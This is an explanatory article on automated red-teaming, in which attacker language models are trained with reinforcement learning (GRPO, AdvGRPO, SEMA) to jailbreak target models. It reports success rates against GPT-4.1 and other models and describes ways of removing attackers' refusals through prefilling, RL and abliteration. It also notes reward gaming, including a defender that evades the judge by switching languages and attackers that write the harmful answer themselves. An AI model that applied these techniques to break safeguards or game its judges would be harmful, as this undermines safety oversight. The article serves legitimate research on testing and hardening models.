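# Automated Red-Teaming: Using Attacker Language Models to Oversee Other Models

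## The attacker, the target and the judge

Automated red-teaming tests and trains language models by having one model, the attacker, write inputs meant to make another model, the target, fail. A judge, which may be a third model, a small classifier or a fixed rule, decides whether each of the target's answers counts as a failure. A failure is whatever the people running the test want to rule out, such as an insult, leaked private data, help with a crime, or the refusal of a harmless request.

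*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) traces red-teaming, originally a military term, to American Cold War simulations of the 1960s. A red team played the adversary, and a blue team repaired the weaknesses the red team exposed. Cybersecurity and airport security adopted the practice before AI developers did. The paper compares running an ordinary benchmark to rerunning a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to finding new bugs and writing tests for them.

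### Why someone has to go looking

A person can often tell whether a model's reply is acceptable, but cannot read every reply that a widely used model gives or think of every prompt that its users will type. Suppose a model fails on one ordinary prompt in a million. A team that reads 10,000 randomly drawn replies has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, while a service that answers ten million prompts a day produces about ten failures in that time. Training on ordinary inputs can also miss rare failures, because a failure that never occurs in the training sample cannot affect what the model learns.

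In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, an alignment researcher, divided the problem of aligning AI systems into two parts, crediting the division to fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The first is that people may be unable to tell a good action from a bad one, and so cannot give a useful training signal. The second is that a system that behaves well on average may still, on rare occasions, fail catastrophically. Good average performance is enough unless a single action can do great harm, in which case the worst case matters.

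Red-teaming helps with rare failures, but much less with bad actions that people cannot recognise, because searching for failures requires a way to identify them.

### What human red-teaming found, and what it missed

The best-documented early effort used human attackers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI developer Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and collected 38,961 attacks. Workers tried to make an assistant say something harmful in conversations that usually lasted one to four turns. At every turn, they saw two replies and picked the worse one. This gave them two chances per turn to find a failure and produced pairs of replies from which a model could learn what people consider harmful. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They reported a successful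 attack about 35% of the time.

Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack, which makes a large search expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) sampled half a million test questions from a model. Paying workers for that many at the lower rate would have cost $750,000.

The paid attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers wrote some 80% of them. Some workers filled in a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, because they were paid by the task and a template was quick to reuse. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks on the models' ability to write programs, although the models had trained partly on Python code. The dataset also lacked attacks that asked a model to play a malevolent character, which worked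 well in the researchers' own informal testing.

Judging was also difficult. Some attacks asked how to make weapons or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether the workers had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. When reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

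Experts can fill some of these gaps, but there are few of them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals to probe GPT-4, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. The shortage is worse in some languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) notes that qualified red-teamers are scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

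### The loop

Perez and colleagues replaced the human attacker with a language model and described the procedure in three steps. Here $p_a(x)$ is the probability that the attacker produces the input $x$, and $p_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target replies to $x$ with $y$.

1. The attacker samples an input $x$ from $p_a(x)$.
2. The target samples a reply $y$ from $p_t(y \mid x)$.
3. The judge returns a score $r(x, y)$, which is high if the reply is a failure.

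The attacker's average score is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_a,\; y \sim p_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big].$$

The average accounts for randomness in both the attacker's inputs and the target's replies. Randomness in the replies matters because a target that samples them may refuse the same prompt nineteen times and comply on the twentieth.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a similar loop but adds a goal generator, which proposes specific unwanted behaviours to elicit. The attacker then expands each goal into several candidate attacks.

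A developer can use the attacker as it is, prompting it for test questions and sampling a great many, or train it, usually with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more probable. Here the judge's score is the reward, so training tends to raise the average described above. The algorithm needs only the target's replies and the judge's scores, not access to the internal workings of either, so the method also works on a model that outsiders can reach only through a paid service.

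The score alone places no value on readable prose or on variety. Left to maximise it, an attacker can settle on a single successful question, an outcome known as diversity collapse. Many training schemes therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_a}\!\left[\log \frac{p_a(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right].$$

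The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a copy of the attacker from before this stage of training. If the reference would write a question with probability 0.01 and the attacker now writes it with probability 0.5, the logarithm for that question is $\log 50$, about 3.9. The logarithm is zero if the probability has not changed. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the attacker is penalised for moving away from the reference. A high $\beta$ keeps the attacker close to ordinary, varied text but limits how far it can specialise in what works, so lowering $\beta$ allows more successful attacks with less variety.

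### Counting successes, and what the count leaves out

The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge marks as failures of the target. Some studies count attacks and others count attack goals, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose an attacker makes ten attacks on each of 100 goals, and 50 of the 1,000 attacks succeed. The rate per attack is 5%. If a goal counts as reached once any attack on it works, the rate per goal could be as low as 5%, if all the successes are on five goals, or as high as 50%, if they are on fifty different goals. Comparing two published rates means little unless the reader knows whether each counts attacks or goals, how many tries the attacker had and which judge was used (see *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026).

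Coverage measures how much of the target's real range of failures the attacks reach. Ten thousand successful attacks that all exploit one weakness give a high success rate but poor coverage. Nobody can calculate coverage directly, because that would require a complete list of the target's failures, and no such list exists. Researchers instead use indirect evidence, such as how much the attacks differ from one another or how many categories of harm they touch. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that many evaluations report attack success with too little attention to novelty and category coverage, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has become more secure overall or has only adapted to a familiar set of attacks.

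How much coverage matters depends on what the attacks are for. Developers who test a model before release want to know what could go wrong and whether one safeguard works better than another, so if the attacks leave a kind of failure unexplored, the test misses something they wanted to learn. Attacks can also serve as training data. Ganguli and colleagues used their workers' choices between replies to train a model that scores harmlessness, then used the scores both to filter an assistant's replies and to train new assistants. Anthropic (2022) reported that models built with this data were in general less susceptible to attack. The filtered assistants were the hardest to break, but Ganguli and colleagues observed that they tended to stay harmless by being evasive, which a count of harmful replies does not penalise.

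A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once the target has learned to resist it, so some developers keep the attacker running while the target trains to look for new weaknesses after each repair. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) is a recent example, with a language model as judge. The target here is also a defender, since it learns from the attacks it receives.

### Adversarial training as an oversight idea

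Image-recognition researchers were already training classifiers on deliberately misleading pictures when Christiano proposed a standing opponent as a safeguard against catastrophe. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), he defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. He assumed an oracle, at first perhaps a human reviewer, that can judge whether a record of what a system observed and did is catastrophic. The oracle is available during training but not after the system is deployed, when nobody has time to review each action.

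With unlimited computing power, developers could solve the problem by running the system in every possible situation before each real task. If any run ended in catastrophe, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Christiano argued that this process converges if the underlying learning algorithm is competent. But the search is impractically large, since a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of only twenty fragments.

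So he replaced the exhaustive search with a game. The system $A$ acts, and an adversary $B$ plays the environment. If the oracle judges the resulting record catastrophic, $B$ receives a reward of +1, $A$ receives the record as a training example with reward −1, and the count of $B$'s consecutive failures restarts. Otherwise $B$ receives −1. Once $B$ has failed $N$ times in a row, $A$ moves on to a real task. $B$, $A$ and the oracle correspond to the attacker, the defender and the judge in today's red-teaming loop.

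Two of Christiano's conditions still apply. First, the oracle should mark a record as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. Otherwise the adversary could win with situations that no system should have to handle. A reader of the post added that some environments will produce the catastrophic outcome whatever the system does, so the oracle has to judge the system's own actions, not just outcomes. Second, the scheme protects against real situations only if the adversary $B$ is good enough that its failure to find a catastrophe means the world will not produce one either. Christiano called this a hope, and did not think the approach could work on its own.

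*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, written by a researcher whom Christiano mentored at OpenAI, applies the proposal to models that perform well throughout training but still behave unacceptably on some input. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) applied adversarial training to a language generation task. People still played the adversary, with help from a software tool.

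### What people still supply

Automation takes over the search for failures, and usually the judging too, but people still have to define failure because harm depends on the setting. Verma and colleagues point out that an invented detail may help a novelist but ruin a piece of legal advice. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* defines different kinds of failure in different ways. A language model grades replies against a written policy, while a simple check for refusals detects over-refusal without a model as judge. People wrote the policy and decided to count refusals of harmless requests.

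*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) lets people state new goals in ordinary language, but this doesn't make it easier to judge whether an attack has met them. Its researchers would have preferred human evaluation to automated scoring, and for unfamiliar goals they would have needed specialists to judge whether a reply was harmful. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) acknowledges that language models used as judges are subject to the same biases and failures as the models they evaluate. Developers also haven't automated away the need for local knowledge. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a method for generating attacks across languages and places, needed fact-checkers who knew the places to select and assess the claims, and researchers who knew the languages to interpret the results.

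People also choose what an automated attacker looks for. Every benchmark fixes a threat model, meaning the harms, attack types and contexts that it includes. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) grants that automated attackers find more vulnerabilities than human ones on current benchmarks, and do so faster and more cheaply, but these results were obtained within the benchmarks' threat models. The note describes a "threat-model coverage gap" between the population that the designers had in mind and the population that ends up using the system. Searching faster within the same threat model does not close that gap.

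## How a model learns to attack another model

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tried four ways of building an attacker, from prompting alone to reinforcement learning. They used the same target for all four, so their experiment shows what each method adds.

The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from the AI company DeepMind. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, which the researchers had trained to predict whether a reply was offensive, given the conversation so far. The attacker wrote questions that might open a casual conversation.

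### Four methods and one chatbot

**Zero-shot prompting** gives the attacker an instruction and no examples. Perez and colleagues gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. The prompt didn't ask for provocative questions, and only about 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive. Even if all of those drew offensive replies, more than a third of the failures would still have come from questions a polite user might ask. A zero-shot attacker doesn't learn from the replies, so its later questions are no more likely to succeed than its earlier ones.

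**Few-shot prompting** puts examples in the prompt. The researchers added five earlier questions to the list before Gopher continued it. They favoured questions that had worked, drawing each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive and $T$ was 0.1. A question with $r = 0.9$ was about 3,000 times ($e^8$) as likely to be drawn as one with $r = 0.1$. The attacker's parameters did not change, and its only information about the target came from those five questions. This method raised the share of offensive replies while keeping the questions about as varied.

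**Supervised fine-tuning** changes the attacker's parameters to make the successful questions more probable. Here, the attacker trained on 90% of the 18,444 successes, with only one pass through them to avoid overfitting and preserve variety. The fine-tuned attacker drew about as many offensive replies as the few-shot one, with less variety. It learned only from successful questions that the zero-shot search had found, not from the roughly 480,000 that failed or from the target's replies to anything it wrote after fine-tuning.

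**Reinforcement learning** uses those new replies. Perez and colleagues had the fine-tuned attacker write new questions and rewarded it according to how offensive the judge rated the replies. They used advantage actor-critic, an algorithm in which a second component, the critic, learns to predict the reward. Training makes an output more probable if its reward is higher than the critic predicted and less probable if it is lower. They repeated the training with three strengths of KL penalty. With the weakest, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, more than ten times the zero-shot rate. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because asking this chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply.

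The attacker trained with the strongest of the three penalties gave a less extreme result. Its questions were about as varied as a set written by paid human adversaries, and they drew offensive replies about as often. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the attackers trained with reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models find different failures.

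No method produced both the most successful and the most varied attacks. Supervised fine-tuning looks like the weakest choice, since few-shot prompting was as successful, produced more variety, and required no training. However, reinforcement learning started from the supervised fine-tuned model.

The Gopher chatbot was an easy target by later standards, because its good behaviour depended on a written prompt. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) compared similar methods on three newer models with safety training. Each attacker had one attempt at each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of attack goals. An attacker fine-tuned on successful attacks succeeded on 24.6% of the requests on average. One trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, succeeded on 26.8%, and one trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on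 75.0%. The two weaker methods learned from a fixed collection of attacks, while reinforcement learning kept producing new ones and testing them on a live model.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of the recent attackers discussed here learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. GRPO measures whether an attack did better than expected by comparing it with others that the same attacker wrote for the same goal, so it doesn't need a critic. One round of training has four steps.

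1. The attacker writes a group of $G$ attacks on one attack goal.
2. The target replies to each attack, and the judge gives each reply a score $r_i$.
3. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which states how far the attack was above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

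4. The algorithm adjusts the attacker so that attacks with a positive advantage become more probable and attacks with a negative advantage become less probable.

Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks, and the judge scores each one 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. If four succeed, the mean $\mu$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433$, or about −0.58. If only one attack succeeds, the mean falls to 0.0625 and the standard deviation to about 0.242, so the success has an advantage of about +3.87.

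| Successes among 16 attacks | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success therefore changes the attacker more than a common one, which helps it learn quickly from a new discovery. But if the judge wrongly counts one harmless reply as a success in a group of failures, the attack that produced it also gets +3.87.

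The fourth step has a brake. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and GRPO adjusts the probability of each token in the attack. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the updated attacker divided by its probability when the attack was written. The algorithm tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

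where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value used in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a token in a successful attack brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. The attacker then has to write new attacks and collect new scores before it can move further in that direction. Clipping limits each round, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model over many rounds.

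GRPO compares each attack's score only with the others in its group, so the attacker learns nothing when all the scores are the same. If all 16 attacks fail, each score equals the mean and every numerator in the formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves the fraction undefined, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* sets the advantage to zero. The same happens if all 16 succeed.

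This is a serious problem against a well-defended target. An attacker that succeeds once in 100 attempts will have no successes in 85% of its groups of 16, and one that succeeds once in 1,000 will have none in 98%. Most of the computing time then goes to groups that don't change the attacker. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses weakened versions of the target to give the attacker something to learn from before it can succeed against the real one. A judge that gives partial credit also helps, because the failures in a group can then receive different scores.

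Most available language models have had safety training, and many refuse to write attacks. When Feng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a small Llama model from Meta, the model kept refusing and never learned to attack. They solved this by supplying the first characters of its answer, so that it continued writing, and then fine-tuning it on what it wrote. After this fine-tuning, the model learned steadily.

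### One message or a conversation

The simplest attacker writes a single message. An attacker with several turns can build a context that makes a final question harmful, even though the question would look harmless alone. It also has far more to search through, because each extra turn multiplies the number of possible conversations.

SEMA reduces the search by having the attacker write all its messages in advance. The researchers send them to the target one at a time, regardless of its replies, and the judge scores only the last reply. Because the whole script is a single output, unmodified GRPO can train the attacker. Writing in advance also prevents the target from steering the conversation. An attacker that responds to a polite deflection may follow it into a harmless discussion and end with a harmless answer. Feng and colleagues call this intent drift.

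Researchers trained attackers with limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns. Attacks succeeded more often as the limit rose to seven turns, but less often at ten. They suspect that the attacker, which had only three billion parameters, couldn't reliably write ten good messages in a row.

A prewritten script can't react to a refusal or take advantage of an early success. If the target gives a harmful answer on the third turn, the script continues, and the target may be refusing again by the seventh. A judge that looks only at the last reply then records the attack as a failure.

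*Automatic LLM Red Teaming* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) treats the conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn, the attacker receives the conversation so far, chooses a message and gets the target's reply. Training estimates how much each choice contributes to later success, so a message can be valuable for what it makes possible two turns later. The attacker works at two levels. The upper level selects one of ten short guides, such as a persona to adopt, and the lower level writes the message token by token. Belaire and colleagues also object that many evaluations don't show the target the earlier turns. This makes attacks look stronger than they are, because a target given only the latest message can't detect where the conversation is heading.

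An attacker that reads replies is harder to train because the algorithm has to determine how much credit each message gets. Suppose the first message sets the scene, the second draws a refusal, and the third succeeds. If all three share the score of the final reply, training reinforces the second message along with the others. *Learning to Attack and Defend* instead scores each turn by the reply it drew, so the second message gets almost no credit. This also undervalues the first message, whose reply was harmless but made the third message possible. The paper partly corrects for this with a separate score for how well the messages build on one another. *MJ* (2026) also modifies GRPO for conversations, calculating the group-relative credit separately for each turn.

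The attacker also needs a rule for when to stop. Most attackers that read replies consult a judge after every turn and end the conversation when it reports a success. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SEMA, argues that this inflates the results, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same reply and the attack stops at the first favourable one. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, an attacker with seven turns will get at least one false success in about 30% of conversations. Using the same judge for the final score makes this worse, because it may repeat its mistake.

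SEMA-Auto therefore trains the attacker to decide whether to continue. Reinforcement learning alone didn't work. Within one or two updates, the attacker either always stopped after its first message or never stopped, and it didn't recover. One reason is that whether stopping is right depends on the target's latest reply, but GRPO only scores the whole conversation relative to others. Another is that once the attacker no longer tries stopping, there are no examples of stopping to reward. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on conversations labelled with the correct decisions. They then kept training its decisions on correct answers while using reinforcement learning to improve its messages.

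SEMA-Auto was tested against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large openly released model that was not used in its training. It succeeded on 76.0% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench with one attempt each, in an average of 3.0 turns. The best attacker with a prewritten plan succeeded on 54.8% in seven turns, and the best existing attacker that reads replies succeeded on 43.8% in 3.7 turns. Reading replies therefore did not by itself make an attacker better than one with a prewritten plan. SEMA-Auto had trained on 80% of AdvBench, so its 76.0% partly measures success on familiar goals.

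### What training adds, and how far it carries over

*Learning to Attack and Defend* gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. Its method, AdvGRPO, first trained attackers against a fixed target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then trained attacker and defender together. The attackers were Alibaba's Qwen models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The single-turn attackers wrote eight attacks per goal in each group. The multi-turn attackers started from the trained single-turn ones, read each reply, and had up to three turns in training and five in the tests. Each run took 200 training steps on one machine with four graphics processors.

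The table gives the share of attack goals on which GPT-4.1 produced a harmful reply, before and after the attacker models' training. The untrained attackers had the same instructions as the trained ones.

| Attacker | AdvBench before | AdvBench after | HarmBench before | HarmBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 15.8% | 72.5% | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several turns | 27.5% | 90.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
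| Qwen2.5-14B, one turn | 23.3% | 79.1% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, several turns | 59.1% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one turn, with reasoning | 0.0% | 79.1% | 0.5% | 71.0% |

Some of the improvement in the multi-turn results comes from the extra turns alone. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model went from 23.3% to 59.1% on AdvBench when given more turns. The smaller model gained much less, and training nearly closed the gap between the two models.

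Before training, the reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before answering, typically deliberated at length, recognised that the request was adversarial and refused. Without any successful attacks, GRPO would have had no differences in score to learn from, but AdvGRPO also scored the attacker's prompts and reasoning, so scores still varied somewhat within groups. After about ten steps, the model had largely stopped censoring itself.

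The researchers then tried the attackers on three small, openly released models that had not been used in training. The multi-turn attacker with 14 billion parameters succeeded on 88.3% to 92.5% of AdvBench goals and 82.0% to 88.5% of HarmBench goals, close to its results on GPT-4.1. The single-turn version's success rate fell further, to as low as 61.0% on HarmBench.

These results come from transferring attacks from a fairly strong target to weaker ones, which is the favourable direction. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 as the training target because they found that attacks learned against a stronger model transferred better. Attacks can sometimes transfer to stronger models too. SEMA's attackers trained only against Llama models with at most eight billion parameters, yet one of them achieved 84.5% of HarmBench goals on GPT-4.1. That approach no longer works on the most heavily defended models.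 Feng and colleagues describe GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's openly released GPT-oss-120B as out of reach for an attacker trained only on an eight-billion-parameter Llama. They had to train SEMA-Auto directly against each one, and it then achieved an average of 59.6% of HarmBench goals, 13.8 points above the best earlier method. If an attacker trained on a cheaper substitute finds nothing wrong with a frontier model, the reason may be the attacker's training rather than the model's safety.

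*Learning to Attack and Defend* also compares its attacker with SEMA's, using a Qwen model of the same size for both. SEMA did slightly better on AdvBench in three of four cases, while AdvGRPO did better on HarmBench against every target, by 6.5 points on GPT-4.1 and by 9 to 10.5 on the other three. The paper suggests that reading replies makes an attacker more flexible, while writing scripts in advance encourages it to overfit to its training goals. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because AdvGRPO trained against GPT-4.1 and SEMA against much smaller Llama models, so the difference may come from the training target. SEMA must also have seen some of the AdvBench test goals in training, since it trained on 80% of the collection and the test used 25% of it.

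### Willingness is not skill

A model that no longer refuses anything is not necessarily good at writing attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* tested several such models against GPT-4.1, and they did poorly. A Llama model that had undergone abliteration, which removes an internal pattern associated with refusing, succeeded on about 14% of goals with one message and did no better in conversation. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests succeeded on about 12% of goals in conversation.

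Qwen2.5-14B is the most telling case because the paper tested it with and without refusals. Researchers had removed the refusals from one version by rewarding it for harmful answers. In conversation, that version succeeded on 52.5% of AdvBench goals and 55.0% of HarmBench goals, while the ordinary version reached 59.1% and 60.0%. Removing the refusals did not improve the success rate and may have lowered it. AdvGRPO training raised the ordinary version's success rate to 90% or more.

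The untrained model lacked technique. In one example, it surrounded its attack with remarks that gave away the purpose, and its fictional setting mostly restated the forbidden request. After training, it left out the remarks and used the setting to shape what the attack asked for. A model can also use a technique developed elsewhere. The fine-tuned version of GPT-4o rose from 11.6% to 45.8% on AdvBench when it followed Crescendo, an existing procedure for gradually escalating a conversation.

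The paper concludes that removing refusals is "necessary but insufficient" for training an attacker. The claim that it is insufficient is well supported, at least for the relatively small models that make up most of the test. Removing refusals is necessary only in the sense that an attacker has to write attacks. It didn't require a separate step here, since the strongest attackers began as ordinary safety-trained models and reinforcement learning removed their refusals as they learned to attack.

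### Goals that the attacker has never practised

All of these attackers were trained on harmful requests much like those in the tests. A developer may want to test for something quite different, such as whether a coding assistant will recommend software packages that don't exist. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, published by NVIDIA in April 2026, tested how well an attacker that accepts goals in ordinary language performs on goals it wasn't trained on.

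The researchers began with descriptions of goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. A large language model expanded each description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. By combining the examples and disguises, they produced 36,220 training prompts. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a safety-trained model with about eight billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output that didn't follow the required format.

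Most of the training goals involved offensive language, such as insults, slurs and threats. The researchers held a set of mainly technical goals out of training, including malware, code that imports nonexistent packages, and control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal. These goals were expanded into examples and disguises in the same way, so the attacker had some help even with subjects it had not trained on.

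Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the training goals, a gain of 51 points, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on the new goals, a gain of 8.5 points. Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, did better on the new goals, at 37.8%. The researchers had selected their best attacker by its performance on the training goals, which evidently did not identify the one that would generalise best.

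The fall from 85% to 29.35% overstates how much harder the new goals were, because the judge also changed. A language model using the yes-or-no questions judged success on the training goals, while garak's detectors, which mostly search for fixed patterns in text, judged success on the new ones. The detectors erred in both directions. The malware detector checked only whether the output contained code, so it could count a harmless script as a success, and it missed code in some programming languages. The comparison with the untrained model is more reliable because the same detector judged both attackers.

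The attacker scored zero on some of the new goals both before and after training, because the expansion step had changed them so much that they no longer matched what the detector was looking for. In one case, the detector searched for an image link that could leak data, but the attacker's instructions didn't make clear that the link had to be an image. More training could not have fixed this, and the researchers recommend checking the descriptions of new goals carefully.

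More training could make the attacker less general. Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the training prompts, but success on some of the new goals peaked earlier. The researchers suspect that after the first pass the attacker was overfitting to the training goals.

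## What the attacker is rewarded for

An overseer may want readable attacks that draw seriously harmful replies on one particular subject. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker toward these goals only to the extent that the reward measures them. If the reward doesn't measure readability, training does little to keep the attacks readable. If the judge used to compute the reward makes mistakes, attacks that score well because of those mistakes become more common during training.

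### A flag or a score

The simplest reward is a flag that is 1 if the judge records a failure by the target and 0 otherwise, much like the reward in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. A flag is easy to check, because anyone who reads the target's reply can say whether it deserved a 1. But GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails.

A graded score can distinguish between failed attacks. Suppose an attacker writes four attacks that all fail, and the judge scores the replies 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. A binary success flag would give all four an advantage of zero. The graded scores give advantages of −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71, so training favours the fourth attack.

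If the fourth attack had succeeded and earned a flag of 1, its advantage would have been +1.73. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so a small difference in score between failed attacks can change the attacker about as much as a success would. This helps if the higher score means the target came closer to complying. But if the judge scored a refusal higher only because it was longer, the attacker learns to elicit longer refusals.

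AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, uses a graded score. Its judge, GPT-4.1, gives the target's reply three marks from 0 to 10, for how closely it addresses the attack goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($h$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack score is

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(h + d)}{200}.$$

Because $a$ multiplies the rest, a reply that ignores the goal scores zero however long it is. But harm and detail are added, so a high mark for one can make up for a low mark for the other. A detailed, harmless reply that is fully on topic has $a = 10$, $h = 0$ and $d = 10$, and scores 0.5. AdvGRPO ends a conversation early only when the score passes 0.9, so this reply would not count as a win, but in a group of refusals it would still have by far the highest advantage. Multiplying all three marks would prevent this, but a harmful reply that lacked detail would then score zero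 too, which would remove some of the early signal that makes a graded score useful.

### Paying for more than success

The attack score depends only on the target's reply, so AdvGRPO has a second channel, the prompt score, for the attacker's own message. The judge scores the message on faithfulness to the attack goal ($f$), following the strategy in the attacker's instructions ($s$) and coherence ($k$). Attackers that reason before writing have a third channel, which scores their reasoning on commitment to the task ($m$), conciseness ($n$) and faithfulness to the goal ($g$).

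$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{f\,(s + k)}{200}, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \frac{m\,(n + g)}{200}.$$

The reward multiplies the prompt score by faithfulness because an attacker can otherwise drift towards an easier goal and write fluent messages about it. It multiplies the reasoning score by commitment because safety-trained models often reason their way to a refusal, which is useless here even if the reasoning is concise and faithful.

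The score for coherence helps keep attacks readable. An attacker free to write any string of characters may find one that makes the target misbehave but that no user would type. *RedRFT* (2025), a framework for comparing attackers trained with reinforcement learning, penalizes "gibberish" separately, based on the same judge's report that provides the score for unsafe content. The KL penalty also helps by keeping the attacker's output close to ordinary text.

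In conversations, AdvGRPO's attackers often began to answer the attack goal themselves instead of drawing the answer out of the target. If the target merely tidies up the attacker's harmful text, its reply can look like a safety failure even though the target has revealed little. The researchers added a fixed rule that sets the prompt score to zero if the attacker's message contains signs of an answer, such as code blocks, headings or numbered lists. The rule is crude, since it misses answers written in plain paragraphs and doesn't affect the attack score, which has twice the weight.

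Another rule covers changes of language by the defender. In training, the defender gets a higher reward when the judge finds less harm in its replies, so it could gain by replying in a language that the judge handles poorly. If the goal is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the reply are non-Latin, the defender's reward is set to zero. The rule doesn't catch a switch to another language written in Latin script, such as French.

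### Why the channels are normalised separately

AdvGRPO gives the attack score a weight of 1 and the prompt score a weight of 0.5. Adding the weighted scores and applying GRPO's formula to the total would make each score's influence depend on how much it varies within the group, as well as on its weight. In the following invented group of four attacks, the attack scores differ widely and the prompt scores hardly at all.

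| Attack | Attack score | Prompt score | Advantage, scores added first | Advantage, channels normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.60 | −1.06 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.70 | −0.94 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.60 | +0.94 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.70 | +1.06 | +1.34 |

When the scores are added first, attacks 3 and 4 get nearly the same advantage, so the better-written message makes almost no difference. The attack score has sixteen times the influence of the prompt score, although its weight is only twice as large.

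Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy in *GDPO*, a paper on reinforcement learning with several rewards. GDPO first normalises each channel within the group, so that every channel has the same spread, and only then weights the channels and adds them. It then rescales the result across the whole training batch to keep the advantages at a steady size. The last column shows the result if these four attacks were the whole batch. The ratio of influence is now two to one, as intended.

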